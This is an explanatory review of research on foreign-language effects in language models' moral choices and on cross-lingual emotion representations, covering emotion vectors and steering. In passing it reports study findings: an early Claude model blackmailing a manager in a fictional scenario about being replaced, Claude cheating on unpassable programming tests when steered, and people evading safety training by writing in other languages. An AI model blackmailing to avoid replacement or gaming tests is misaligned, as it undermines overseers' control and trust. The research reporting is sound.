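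Translation could matter more. Li and colleagues translated the Reddit stories into Chinese with the model DeepSeek-R1. When they used Google Translate instead, the average shift towards leniency fell from 5.6 to 2.6 percentage points. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but DeepSeek-R1's wording may have produced part of the shift. This objection applies less to Touchent's experiment, because the prompt stayed in English and Claude Sonnet still launched much less often when it reasoned in Japanese.

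Refusals can also distort a percentage. Li and colleagues excluded refusals and other invalid answers, leaving as few as 762 verdicts on the 847 Reddit stories in some conditions. If 40% of those 762 verdicts went against the writer, the figure for all 847 stories could be as high as 46%, if every missing verdict would have gone the same way. That six-point gap is larger than many of the differences between languages. Jin and colleagues avoided most refusals by starting the answer themselves with words such as "it should save", but a model forced to choose may pick an option it would otherwise have rejected.

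Safety training could even produce the human pattern. Touchent cites studies in which people got around models' safety training by writing in languages other than English. If post-training uses mainly English examples to teach a model to object to killing, the model might be more willing to push the man in other languages. This explanation would resemble the theory that norms come to mind less readily in a foreign language, but it wouldn't require emotion to weaken.

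### Risky choices

No published study seems to have given models the gain and loss versions of the same problem in several languages to see whether the framing effect shrinks, or to have compared loss aversion across languages in this way. The closest is *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), which included a French scenario about a border conflict among its English ones. In the French scenario, models chose to escalate 6.4% of the time in the loss version and 3.3% in the gain version, both much higher than in the English scenarios. But because only one scenario was in French, the higher rates could be due to the language, the story or both.

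*Are LLMs Rational Investors?* (2024) reports a "framing effect" between Chinese and English, but uses the term for any change in a model's answers after translation. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) asked two OpenAI models to imitate the risk preferences of people in Nanjing and Hong Kong. Prompting in Chinese rather than English increased the models' errors, making them more cautious when they were already too cautious and less cautious when they weren't cautious enough. If a foreign language weakened their loss aversion, it should instead make them consistently bolder.

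Choices between a small reward now and a larger one later also vary with language. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), GPT-4 chose the larger, later reward 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% in Russian, but the languages ranked in a considerably different order when the model reasoned before answering. This change fits the no-counterpart view better than it fits a stable effect of language.

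A proper test of whether a foreign language reduces framing effects would need models that show the effect in their dominant language, since otherwise there is nothing to reduce. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of 20 models in which conversational models were sensitive to the frame but reasoning models were not.

The test would also need new problems, because the disease problem may be in the models' training data, probably with more discussion in English than in Korean. A model could therefore repeat the usual human answers in English but solve the problem without them in Korean. The framing effect would then disappear in Korean, as it does in people using a foreign language, but only because the model had memorized the English version better.

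### Why a matching answer would not show a matching cause

If researchers ran the two-model test and found that each model made more utilitarian choices outside its dominant language, with guessing, translation and refusals ruled out, the models would show a foreign-language effect in their outputs. But a model could produce this effect just by imitating text, whereas emotion or access to norms may explain it in people.

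In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 the abstracts of three analyses of loss aversion, then offered them bets. The abstracts reported that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily as equal gains. The models' choices were more loss-averse when the abstract reported stronger loss aversion. The models were told to use only the information in the abstract, which probably contributed, but the experiment still shows that a model can behave as if it dreaded losses because it has read that people do.

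Models' training data probably also includes studies of the foreign-language effect. If a researcher tells a model that it is answering in a foreign language, the model could make more utilitarian choices because it has learned from those studies that people do.

In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues gave 12 moral scenarios to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet. People had previously answered the same scenarios in a first or second language. If a model's answers resembled those of the second-language group, it might be imitating such answers without treating any language as foreign.

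Evidence about the cause would have to come from inside the model. Researchers could check whether internal activity associated with distress, or with the rule against killing, is weaker in the non-dominant language. They could then raise it to its level in the dominant language and see whether the model stopped choosing to push the man. If it did, the weaker activity would be part of the cause in the model. People's choices could still change for a different reason, since reduced distress didn't account for the human effect in Geipel and colleagues' experiments.

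## Whether a model has separate emotion concepts for each language

If GPT-4o gives similar advice about a quarrel in English and in Korean, it could have one concept of anger for both languages or a separate, similar one for each. Researchers can't tell which from its answers, so they look for emotion concepts in models' internal activity. This usually requires access to the models' weights, so most of the evidence comes from fairly small models with public weights. The largest commercial models may be organised differently.

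### How researchers find an emotion in a model

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers for every token. To find how the model represents anger, researchers can give it many angry English texts and many neutral ones, then average the numbers for each group. Subtracting the neutral average from the angry one gives an *emotion vector*, a direction that points from neutral texts towards angry ones. If the same direction also separates angry Spanish texts from neutral Spanish texts, the model represents anger in at least partly the same way in both languages.

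Researchers can test whether the model uses that information by *steering* it, which means adding the vector to the model's activity while it runs. Anthropic did this in 2026 with one of its own models. If adding the English anger vector makes the model's Spanish text angrier, the two languages share something that affects the output.

Researchers often compare two vectors by their *cosine*, which depends on the angle between them and not on their lengths. Suppose joy is (3, 1) in English and (2, 2) in Spanish. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. The vectors' lengths are √10 and √8, which multiply to about 8.94, so the cosine is 8 divided by 8.94, or about 0.89. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. A language model's vectors have hundreds or thousands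 of numbers, and two random vectors with that many numbers nearly always have a cosine close to 0. A cosine of 0.3 can therefore reflect a real similarity, although the vectors are still more different than alike.

### Early evidence for English-centred emotion

Havaldar and colleagues examined XLM-RoBERTa, a 2019 model that represents text as numbers but isn't a chatbot. They wanted to know whether training on many languages together had made its representations of emotion words more like English ones. They compared it with four similar models, each trained on a single language (English, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese).

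The numbers inside separately trained models aren't directly comparable, so the researchers compared the distances between emotions instead. They put 271 English emotion words into phrases such as "I feel joy" and machine-translated the phrases. In each language, they measured the distance from each emotion to all the others. If joy is close to elation and far from anger in both English and Spanish, the two sets of distances will correlate. The table shows the average correlations.

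| | English and Spanish | English and Chinese | English and Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each language | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| One multilingual model | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Emotions were more alike across languages in the multilingual model. All the languages could have moved towards a common middle, but English seemed to have moved least. Its distances in the multilingual model correlated at 0.76 with those in the English-only model, while the correlations for the other three languages were between 0.32 and 0.38.

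The correlations for the separate models are probably too low to reflect real cultural differences. The English–Japanese correlation of 0.06 would mean that speakers of the two languages organise their emotions in almost unrelated ways, whereas European Americans' emotions match the Korean pattern fairly well. The four models also learned from different kinds of text. When the researchers measured distance in another way, the English–Spanish correlation for the separate models changed from 0.22 to −0.22, while the one for the multilingual model barely changed. Some of the apparent pull towards English may therefore come from comparing languages within one model rather than across two.

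Havaldar and colleagues also looked for known differences between American and Japanese pride and shame. In XLM-RoBERTa, pride was slightly more positive in English than in Japanese and shame slightly more negative, as they expected. But pride was not more intense in English, and they consider the result inconclusive. On the award scene and five similar ones, GPT-3 did not consistently give words like "proud" a higher probability in English or words like "embarrassed" a higher probability in Japanese.

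They then put 19 questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and eight volunteers judged how natural the answers would be for a native speaker. Chinese and Japanese prompts produced less natural answers than English prompts that began "You live in China" or "You live in Japan". When asked in Japanese about confronting a friend in the friend's home, GPT-4 replied that it would be fun and exciting. But the question used a word that suggests a contest or showdown, so the reply may have been a sensible answer to a different question from the one intended.

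These experiments are old, since even GPT-4 dates from 2023. Havaldar and colleagues could not look inside the GPT models, so their internal evidence comes only from XLM-RoBERTa and a variant of it. Later researchers looked inside models that generate text, used material that native speakers wrote, and tested whether changing a model's internal activity changes its output.

### Similar emotions in newer models

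Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, studied Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral. They took an artificial set of neutral sentences, each rewritten to express different emotions, and used it to find directions for emotions such as anger, fear and envy. They then compared these with directions from texts by human writers. These texts included English and Spanish tweets, German plays from the 18th and 19th centuries, Hindi short stories, Italian comments from YouTube and Facebook, and French articles for children.

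The average cosine similarity between the artificial and human texts ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 for English and from 0.83 to 0.94 for the other languages. In Llama 3.1, it was 0.84 for both English and the other languages before post-training, and rose to 0.93 for English and 0.94 for the others afterwards. None of the models represented emotion consistently in English but in a disorganised way in the other languages.

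However, these figures compare each language with the artificial sentences, not with another language. Two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.84 with a third can have a cosine as low as 0.41 with each other. At 0.94, the minimum is about 0.77, so the figures after post-training are much stronger evidence that the languages resemble each other.

The distances between emotions were less consistent than their directions, particularly in OLMo 2. For example, the direction for anger could be roughly the same in two sets of texts, but anger could be much closer to disgust in one of them. In the post-trained OLMo 2, these distances were severely distorted in about half the layers, but the proportion was similar for English texts (47%) and other languages (51%). The distortion therefore seems to reflect a difference between artificial and real writing more than one between languages.

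Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, compared in more detail how Gemma 2 and Llama 3 represent 26 categories of emotion in English and Chinese. Because a single number in a model's activity often responds to many unrelated things, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, which re-expresses that activity as a much larger set of features, each with a more specific meaning. For every category, they chose up to ten words that people associate with it in each language and recorded which features those words activated.

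They then used the features to predict people's ratings of how pleasant and intense 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese words are. Features that emotion words activated in both languages predicted the ratings about as well as all the model's features together, while features that emotion words activated in neither language did worse.

The overlap is weaker evidence of shared emotion concepts than it may seem. In one analysis of Gemma, the English emotion words activated 8,249 of about 16,000 features, and the Chinese ones activated 7,947. Two random sets of those sizes would have about 4,000 features in common. A formula fitted to the English ratings could also predict the Chinese ones, and vice versa, which is better evidence of sharing.

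These predictions between languages were less accurate than those within a language. The model may represent some emotional meanings differently in Chinese, or Chinese and English speakers may themselves rate some words differently. Either way, the study is good evidence that the two languages share a representation of pleasantness, and weaker evidence about intensity, which was harder to predict. Pleasantness and intensity would not distinguish a Chinese concept of shame from an English one if both were equally unpleasant and intense.

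### A direction that did not transfer

Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, got a less favourable result. They wrote nine short English stories, each for a different emotion, such as a puppy falling over when it sneezes (amusement) and footsteps quickening behind someone at night (fear). They had a model paraphrase each story 50 times, averaged the internal activity for each emotion, and found the direction along which the nine averages differed most. In Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, this direction ran from unpleasant to pleasant. When a positive film review was paired with a negative one, the positive review also scored higher along this direction 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

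The researchers then translated the stories into Japanese, Arabic and Russian, found a new direction for each language, and tested it on the English reviews. In Qwen3-4B, the new directions did no better than guessing. In mT0-base, a much smaller multilingual model, they worked better than the original English direction had in Qwen. The researchers also used Spanish and French stories, and found that the English direction had a cosine of 0.47 with the Spanish one but only 0.16 with the French one.

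Radwan and colleagues attribute Qwen's failure to a bias towards English, but their choice of layer may matter more. They took Qwen's activity from the second-to-last of its 36 layers, where a model is about to produce a word in a particular language. Wu and colleagues used layers between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through their models. A concept could be common to all languages in Qwen's middle layers but no longer appear so near the end. The part of mT0 that reads text doesn't have to produce the next word, which may be why its directions transferred so well.

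The method could also have found the wrong direction. It finds the greatest difference among nine stories, and in Japanese this might have been something other than pleasantness. Qwen could then represent pleasantness well in Japanese without the researchers having detected it. Testing the middle layers with directions fitted explicitly to pleasant and unpleasant Japanese texts would help settle this.

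### Whether the shared activity affects what models do

Reichman and colleagues tested whether emotional activity affects a model's answers by training a small additional network to shift that activity towards a chosen emotion, then checking whether the model named that emotion when asked about a text. Llama 3.1 named it for 9% of English texts before the shift and 83% after it, compared with 8% and 84% in the other languages. The gap between English and the other languages was larger in Ministral, which reached 91% in English and 79% in the others. Emotional activity evidently affects the models' judgments in every language tested, but the trained network could have learned to shift it differently in each one.

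Wu and colleagues also steered their models, making a sentence about a neutral word sound fearful or joyful. But they used a separate set of vectors for each language, so this doesn't show whether a vector from English would make the model's Chinese more fearful.

The most direct causal test across languages used models that process speech. In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons, the individual units of a network, that respond more to one emotion than to others. They searched four models in eight languages, then tested the neurons on the same languages and on four new ones (French, German, Persian and Russian).

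For each language, they selected the 0.5% of neurons most selective for an emotion. When two languages' sets were combined, usually fewer than 10% of the neurons were in both. This is weaker evidence for separate concepts than it seems, because random sets of this size would share only about 0.25%, so even a 5% overlap would be 20 times what chance would produce.

When Zhao and colleagues turned off the anger neurons they had found in English, the models also became worse at recognising anger in the four new languages. Across emotions, the loss was about 6 to 13 percentage points greater than when they turned off neurons for other emotions. Turning off neurons chosen using all eight languages had a larger effect in the new languages, between 8 and 19 points. These results would be hard to explain if the models had a completely separate set of emotion concepts for each language.

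Among the most selective neurons, however, only 30% to 59% of the response to emotion was the same in every language, depending on the model. Zhao and colleagues caution that they had only one collection of recordings per language. Some collections contained acted emotion and others natural speech, and this difference affected the neurons' activity at least as much as how closely related the languages were. Speech also has cues that text lacks. A neuron that responds to shouting could help a model recognise anger in both German and Persian without representing what the speaker is angry about.

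Evidence from written text is mixed. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Singh and colleagues in which emotion neurons from one language failed to generalise to others in multilingual text models. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested steering towards positive or negative sentiment in 11 languages. Vectors built from word lists in several languages worked better than English ones for most languages with moderate or small amounts of training text. This suggests that the model does not simply reuse an English concept of pleasantness for other languages, and that the English vector either captures only part of what the languages have in common or includes details specific to English.

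Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, found that another kind of vector transfers very well between languages. They gave Qwen3-8B sentences with emotion labels and averaged the activity of the 20 parts of the network that best carried information about the task. This average was the vector, which they added to the model's activity when it had no examples to follow. On Chinese sentences, the model's score for naming the right emotions rose from 18.4 to 43.5 out of 100 with a vector from Chinese examples, and to 44.2 with one from English examples. A vector from Chinese examples also raised the score on English sentences from 36.4 to 51.5.

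This is strong evidence that the languages share a representation of the task, but not that they share emotion concepts. The vector in effect gets the model to label emotions, without favouring joy over anger. A person could similarly learn to fill in an emotion questionnaire in English and then apply the same skill in Chinese, even if their concepts of joy and anger differed between the two languages.

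### A shared concept or an English one

A French word and a Chinese word with the same meaning could produce the same activity inside a model because both connect directly to one concept, or because the model first converts both to English. Wendler and colleagues tested this in 2024 on Llama 2, whose training text was mostly English. They gave it tasks such as translating the French word *fleur* into Chinese. They then applied the model's final step, which turns activity into a word, to the middle layers to see which word it would have produced if it had stopped there. The middle layers often favoured the English word "flower", and only the layers near the end favoured the Chinese word.

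Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 works with concepts that lie closer to English than to other languages, rather than translating into English and back. The final step can only express the model's activity as words, so even a concept that belongs to no language would appear as a word in one of them. If "flower" were the closest word, it would appear even though the model had not used it.

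Anthropic's researchers went further in 2025 by intervening in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Mostly the same features represented smallness and the idea of an opposite in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", the model gave a word similar to "small" in each language. They could also change the language of the answer without changing its meaning, as one would expect if the three languages' words for "small" share a concept. The shared features still had stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

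*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) also gives English a special place within a shared system. It describes separate regions of activity for individual languages, a shared region for meaning that is centred on English, and neurons that move information between them. Like the work on Llama 2 and Claude, it is about language in general. No comparable experiment seems to have tested whether a model gets from a Japanese word for shame to its concept through the English word.

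For broad emotions such as joy and anger, the evidence best supports Weinreich's compound arrangement, in which a word and its translation share a concept. A fully coordinate arrangement, with separate concepts for each language, can't easily explain why English neurons affected the recognition of emotion in Persian. But the concepts are only partly shared, and English probably influences the shared part more than other languages do. A subordinative arrangement, in which other languages depend on English words, has less support, although it could apply to languages with very little training text. Researchers could test for it by suppressing the English word "ashamed" inside a model and checking whether the model still processed the Japanese translation correctly.

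This result doesn't rule out the switching view, which is compatible with shared concepts. To test that view, researchers would need to compare how strongly the same event, such as the award, activates pride and embarrassment in English and in Japanese. Most of these studies instead compare the directions of the emotions, which could be the same in both languages whether or not the model switches.

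### Differences that a shared direction can hide

Two vectors can have a very high cosine and still differ in an important way. Suppose the vector for joy is (10, 10, 1) in English and (10, 10, −1) in Japanese. The first two numbers represent pleasantness and intensity, and the third is positive if people should show their joy openly and negative if they should keep it to themselves. The cosine is 0.99, even though the norms are opposite. Such a norm may have little effect on the average of thousands of joyful texts but a large effect on how a model describes a victory party.

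Comparing vectors can just as easily miss differences in what causes an emotion. Researchers find the vector for envy from texts labeled "envy", so it can show how a model represents envy only after someone has decided which texts are envious. For example, English speakers can be jealous of a friend's holiday, but Russian distinguishes *revnost'* (jealousy) from *zavist'* (envy). If researchers label a story about the holiday "envy" in both languages, the vectors may match perfectly without showing whether the English concept of jealousy also covers the story.

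A fixed list of emotions also leaves out concepts that have no equivalent on it. Reichman and colleagues analysed broad categories like sadness and fear, with no separate category for the Russian verb *perezhivat'*, to worry keenly over something. Texts about this feeling would probably count as sadness or fear. Even a list of 26 categories can't show this kind of difference if researchers use the same list for both languages.

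Translated material makes this problem worse. Havaldar and colleagues' 271 English emotion words became only 210 different Chinese phrases because some shared a translation. Any Chinese emotion word without a counterpart on the English list was left out. The comparison could therefore show how closely Chinese matched an English set of emotions, but not what a Chinese set would look like.

Radwan and colleagues' stories have the same limitation. Their story about joy was still about someone receiving an unexpected acceptance letter after it was translated into Japanese, so it couldn't reflect any difference in what Japanese and English writers usually associate with joy. If the translated stories had given the same direction as the English ones in Qwen, this would have shown that the model represented similar events similarly, not that it had learned the same causes of joy from Japanese and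 English text. Translation can also create false differences, as the Japanese question about confronting a friend shows, but it more often biases results towards similarity because the people, events and emotions all come from one culture.

Reichman and colleagues avoided this by using texts that people had written in each language. Their evidence for shared directions is more convincing because they found them across texts as different as Hindi stories and English tweets. But the variety of texts also makes any remaining difference between languages hard to interpret, because a German play from 1800 differs from a tweet in much more than language.

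A better test would use native speakers' stories about similar kinds of events, with the Russian stories labelled *revnost'* or *zavist'* by Russian speakers and the English ones labelled jealousy or envy by English speakers. Researchers could then check whether a model's activity when it processes a story about wanting a friend's holiday is close to its activity for jealousy in English but not to its activity for *revnost'* in Russian. If so, the model would have kept the boundary between the two Russian emotions, even if its general direction for negative feelings was the same in both languages.

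## What could make one of a model's languages emotionally stronger

A model could have the same concept of anger in English and Polish and still activate it more strongly when it reads an English insult. The cosine between two vectors can't reveal this, because it doesn't depend on their length. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* compared a sentiment direction built from several languages with directions built from single languages. In Llama 3.2, the cosine was above 0.99 for English, German, Chinese and Indonesian, and 0.970 for Javanese, which has much less training text. The Javanese direction is nearly the same, but a kind word in Javanese might still move the model only half as far along it. Whether to expect such a difference depends on whether a model has anything like the causes that make a person's second language emotionally weaker.

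### Human causes and their counterparts

| Proposed cause in people | Closest counterpart in a model | What the counterpart predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood learning, with affection and punishment | None | – |
| Bodily arousal | None | – |
| Frequency of use | The language's share of the training text | The dominant language is stronger on every subject |
| Emotional contexts of use | The kinds of text available in the language | Each language is stronger on subjects that its texts treat emotionally |
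| Fluency | How well the model understands the language | The gap disappears when comprehension is equal |
| None | The language of post-training | The gap appears or changes after post-training, in either direction |

A Turkish child learns the force of a reprimand by being scolded. A model trained on Turkish novels can learn that parents use the reprimand and that children cry when they hear it, but it could learn the same from an English translation. Some developers take a model trained mainly on English and train it further on another language, so it learns that language later. But the model had no childhood in English, so the order of training doesn't reproduce what makes a first language emotionally stronger for people. Models also have no counterpart to the stress of speaking a foreign language, which can make people sweat more.

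Emotional context is the best-supported explanation for people and the easiest to apply to models. *Emotionality Differences Between a Native and Foreign Language* attributes its effect to the associative nature of human memory, and a model also learns associations. If most of a model's Polish text came from encyclopedias and government websites, its Polish might resemble a language learned in a classroom. The same amount of text might have a different effect if it included many diaries and love letters.

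Most of the evidence is about each language's share of the training text, and it measures how well models handle emotion in a language rather than how strongly emotion affects them. *Tears or Cheers?* suggests that English prompts gave the best predictions of people's emotions because English dominates the training text. Reichman and colleagues found that shifting a model's internal activity towards an emotion worked particularly well in French, German and Italian. It also worked for many emotions in Hindi, but they suspect that a shortage of data limits it for some emotions in languages with less text. If a model often fails to recognise grief in a Hindi story, it may have misunderstood the story rather than responded less strongly to emotion in Hindi.

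Researchers could separate the two causes by training small models on equal amounts of Polish, using fiction and personal letters for some and technical manuals for others. No published experiment seems to have done this. Won and Hu found that the effect of language on emotional expression varied greatly between models, but they leave the roles of training data and post-training to future work.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

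A difference in strength would matter most if emotion concepts affect what a model does as well as how it writes. The most detailed evidence that they do comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers started with 171 English emotion words, such as "happy", "brooding" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, including a lost scholarship and a neighbour's new fence. The stories had to convey the emotion without using the word or a direct synonym.

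The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activity from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They calculated each emotion's vector by subtracting the average across all emotions from that emotion's average, then removing the main patterns of activity that occurred in unemotional dialogues, since these were likely to reflect something other than emotion.

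The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional language. When a user reported taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to a dangerous level, even though only the number in the message changed.

To test whether the vectors affected preferences, the researchers had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders. They used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating chess players get from their wins and losses. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

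They then steered the model with one vector at a time while it read only half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. By the usual Elo formula, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, steering one of them with "blissful" would make the model choose it about 77% of the time, and steering it with "hostile" would reduce that to about 15%. Across 35 vectors, those whose activation had best predicted the model's preferences also tended to change them most when used for steering (r = 0.85).

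The steered model may have preferred some activities because it no longer recognised them. When the researchers steered it at the same strength with the "blissful" vector and asked it to describe defrauding elderly people, it wrote about making someone's day brighter. At a lower strength, it still understood that the subject was fraud but called it "delightful and heartwarming", which looks more like a change in attitude.

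Much weaker steering also changed what the model did. In one fictional scenario, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an email assistant about to be replaced, and could blackmail the manager in charge. It did so in 22% of runs without steering, 72% with the "desperate" vector at a tenth of the strength used for preferences, and 0% with the "calm" vector at that same strength. Pleasantness alone doesn't explain the effect, since the "happy" and "sad" vectors both made blackmail less common.

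Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns *functional emotions*, meaning that internal emotion concepts cause the model to express itself and behave somewhat like a person influenced by an emotion. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. The researchers do not claim that the model experiences anything.

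They also found no evidence of a lasting mood. The vectors mainly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whether it belongs to the assistant, the user or a character in a story. A person who has just received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the model's "sad" vector may not stay active while it processes one.

The stories and test prompts were in English, and the paper doesn't appear to report an experiment in any other language. Its closest evidence across languages is that the "surprised" vector made a Chinese character associated with shock more likely, along with English words such as "stun". This fits the idea of a concept shared between languages, but it doesn't show that a surprising story in Chinese would activate the vector, or that steering would change the model's choices in Chinese by a similar amount.

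The study suggests how post-training could affect languages unequally. After post-training, vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" were more active just before the model answered, and "playful" and "enthusiastic" were less active. The change was similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts (r = 0.90). If a developer did most of this training in English and its effects only partly carried over to Polish, the model could be more exuberant in Polish than in English, even though it had learned far more from English text.

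### Whether there is any feeling to reduce

A critic can object that a model has neither feelings nor bodily responses, so none of its languages can be emotionally weaker the way a person's second language is. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that human emotions involve hormones, facial expressions and a faster heartbeat, which a model lacks. They also mention the view that emotions fundamentally result from bodily states. If that view is correct, a model has no emotions, and it makes no sense to ask whether they are weaker in Polish.

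A defender of the comparison can reply by defining resonance as the effect of emotional content on a model's decisions, which can be measured without assuming that the model feels anything. Suppose a model helps a university decide whether to let students hand in essays late. Each request has two versions, one in which the student has had a computer problem and one in which her father has just died. The model grants 30% of the computer requests in both languages, but it grants 70% of the bereavement requests in English and only 50% in Polish. Bereavement therefore raises the approval rate by 40 percentage points in English and 20 in Polish, so emotional content has half as much effect in Polish.

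However, this purely functional definition would miss much of what made the human finding interesting. The Greek–English bilinguals showed reduced resonance in their skin conductance but not in their reaction times in the emotional Stroop task.

The functional version also drops the idea that the emotion belongs to someone. When "I love you" feels weak in a second language, it feels weak to a particular person, who may wish it didn't. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same vectors represent the emotions of the assistant, the user and any fictional character. The functional version is still useful for predicting whether a Polish student would get a less sympathetic decision, but not for concluding that the model cares less about her.

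### Stronger wording or a stronger effect

English prompts often produce more emotional wording and higher ratings, a pattern Hu and colleagues call "emotional verbosity". Wording is a kind of behaviour, so it could count as a functional effect. But if a model writes "I'd absolutely love to help!" in English whether the user wants a recipe or comfort after a funeral, the enthusiasm is a habit of style. The wording would be evidence of stronger resonance only if the model's replies to those two requests differed more in English than in other languages.

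Emotional wording can also be a poor guide to what drives a model's behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude programming tasks whose tests it couldn't pass honestly. Cheating rose from about 5% to 70% as they increased steering with the "desperate" vector from strongly negative to strongly positive. In their example, the model's reasoning showed no obvious desperation, so counting emotional expressions would have missed the effect. Reducing the "calm" vector also increased cheating, but this time the model wrote outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

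Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, provide similar evidence from a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. When they steered it towards each of 20 concepts, it used more of that concept's typical words. But the increase correlated only moderately (0.36) with a combined score for how clearly the answers expressed the concept, how well they stayed on the subject and how fluently they read.

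Restrained wording can be equally misleading. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate vectors for emotions that the situation implies but the speaker doesn't express, as when someone who has reason to be angry says "It's okay." Most of these vectors had little in common with the ordinary vector for the same emotion. A model that had learned a Japanese norm of hiding anger might therefore have low activity along the ordinary "angry" vector but high activity along the one for unexpressed anger. A researcher who measured only the ordinary vector would wrongly conclude that anger was weaker in Japanese.

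For now, the stronger wording in English is better evidence of a difference in style than of stronger emotional resonance. The ratings rose for calm as well as excitement, and researchers haven't shown that emotional content changes a model's decisions more in English.

### A test of functional resonance

A fair test would start with pairs of situations like the two requests for more time, one emotional and one neutral. Native speakers of each language should write them, and others should rate how moving they are, to make sure the English stories aren't sadder. The model would then answer factual questions about each situation and name the emotion. Researchers would keep only the pairs on which it scored equally well in both languages. They shouldn't match the languages on the model's ratings of how sad a story is, because a lower rating in Polish could be the effect they are looking for.

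Next, they would measure how much more strongly the emotional version activates an emotion vector than the neutral one does. Scherbakov and colleagues argue that a vector found by comparing calm with the average of many other emotions, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, mostly reflects pleasantness. They prefer to compare each emotion with a named opposite, such as calm with anxious.

To compare how strongly a model represents emotion in two languages, researchers should divide the emotional difference in each language by the normal variation among neutral texts in that language, because the raw size of the activity isn't enough. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered nine small models at similar strengths, and the resulting increase in the target emotion ranged from 17 in one model to 7,591 in another. Most of this variation came from how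 each model's activity is spread out in general, not from how strongly it represents emotion. Two languages in one model could differ in the same way.

Finally, they would steer the model by the same amount in each language and measure how much its choices changed. A story's effect on choices is roughly the difference in activity multiplied by the effect of each unit of activity. In these invented figures, the total effect in Polish is half that in English for two reasons.

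| | Difference in activity | Effect of each unit on approvals | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 units | 20 points | 40 points |
| Polish: weaker response to the story | 1 unit | 20 points | 20 points |
| Polish: weaker influence on choices | 2 units | 10 points | 20 points |

If the Polish story activates the emotion concept less, adding one unit of the emotion vector should raise approvals of the bereavement request from 50% to 70%, the same as in English. If the concept is equally active in both languages but has less influence in Polish, the difference arises in the later steps between the concept and the decision. Researchers should also test an unrelated vector of the same size, because any large disturbance might change the answers. They would have to repeat the test on models with different dominant languages to find out whether a language's share of the training data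 is the cause.

The choice of task and emotion matters too. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that adding a fixed emotional statement to a prompt usually changed accuracy on reasoning and knowledge questions only slightly. If emotion has almost no effect on a task in English, the task can't show whether the effect is weaker in Polish. Fear would be a poor emotion to start with. In the speech models that Zhao and colleagues tested, interventions on fear had weaker and more variable effects than those on anger, happiness and sadness, partly because some models could hardly recognise fear in some languages.

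No published study appears to have carried out this test. The closest is by Scherbakov and colleagues, who had two models write over two million stories in English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German. The stories illustrate 1,036 pairs of opposites, 13 of which are emotional. For each pair, they built a vector from four of the languages and tested it on the fifth. When they compared a story about one concept with a story about its opposite, the vector typically ranked them correctly over 99% of the time. This shows that the vectors transfer between languages, but a vector could rank every Mandarin story correctly even if the gap between the two kinds of story were much smaller in Mandarin than in English.

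They also steered Qwen3-8B in seven languages, using 20 concepts and three harmless prompts, such as one asking the model to describe its favourite season. Another model scored how clearly the answers expressed each concept. At the lowest steering strength, the scores out of 2 were 0.28 for English, German and Spanish together, 0.30 for Mandarin, and 0.24 for Russian, Korean and Arabic together. These similar scores aren't good evidence of equal strength, because the steering was at least ten times stronger than in the main experiments at the same nominal setting, and the answers were already repetitive. At higher strengths, the only concept still expressed was the use of the first person, because the model kept repeating "I".

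The ratings also covered the model's writing, not its decisions. But Scherbakov and colleagues have released their stories, so other researchers could already compare how strongly the 13 emotional pairs separate in each language. They would still need to check that the stories are equally moving across languages and that the model understands them equally well. They would also need to add decisions that the emotions could influence.
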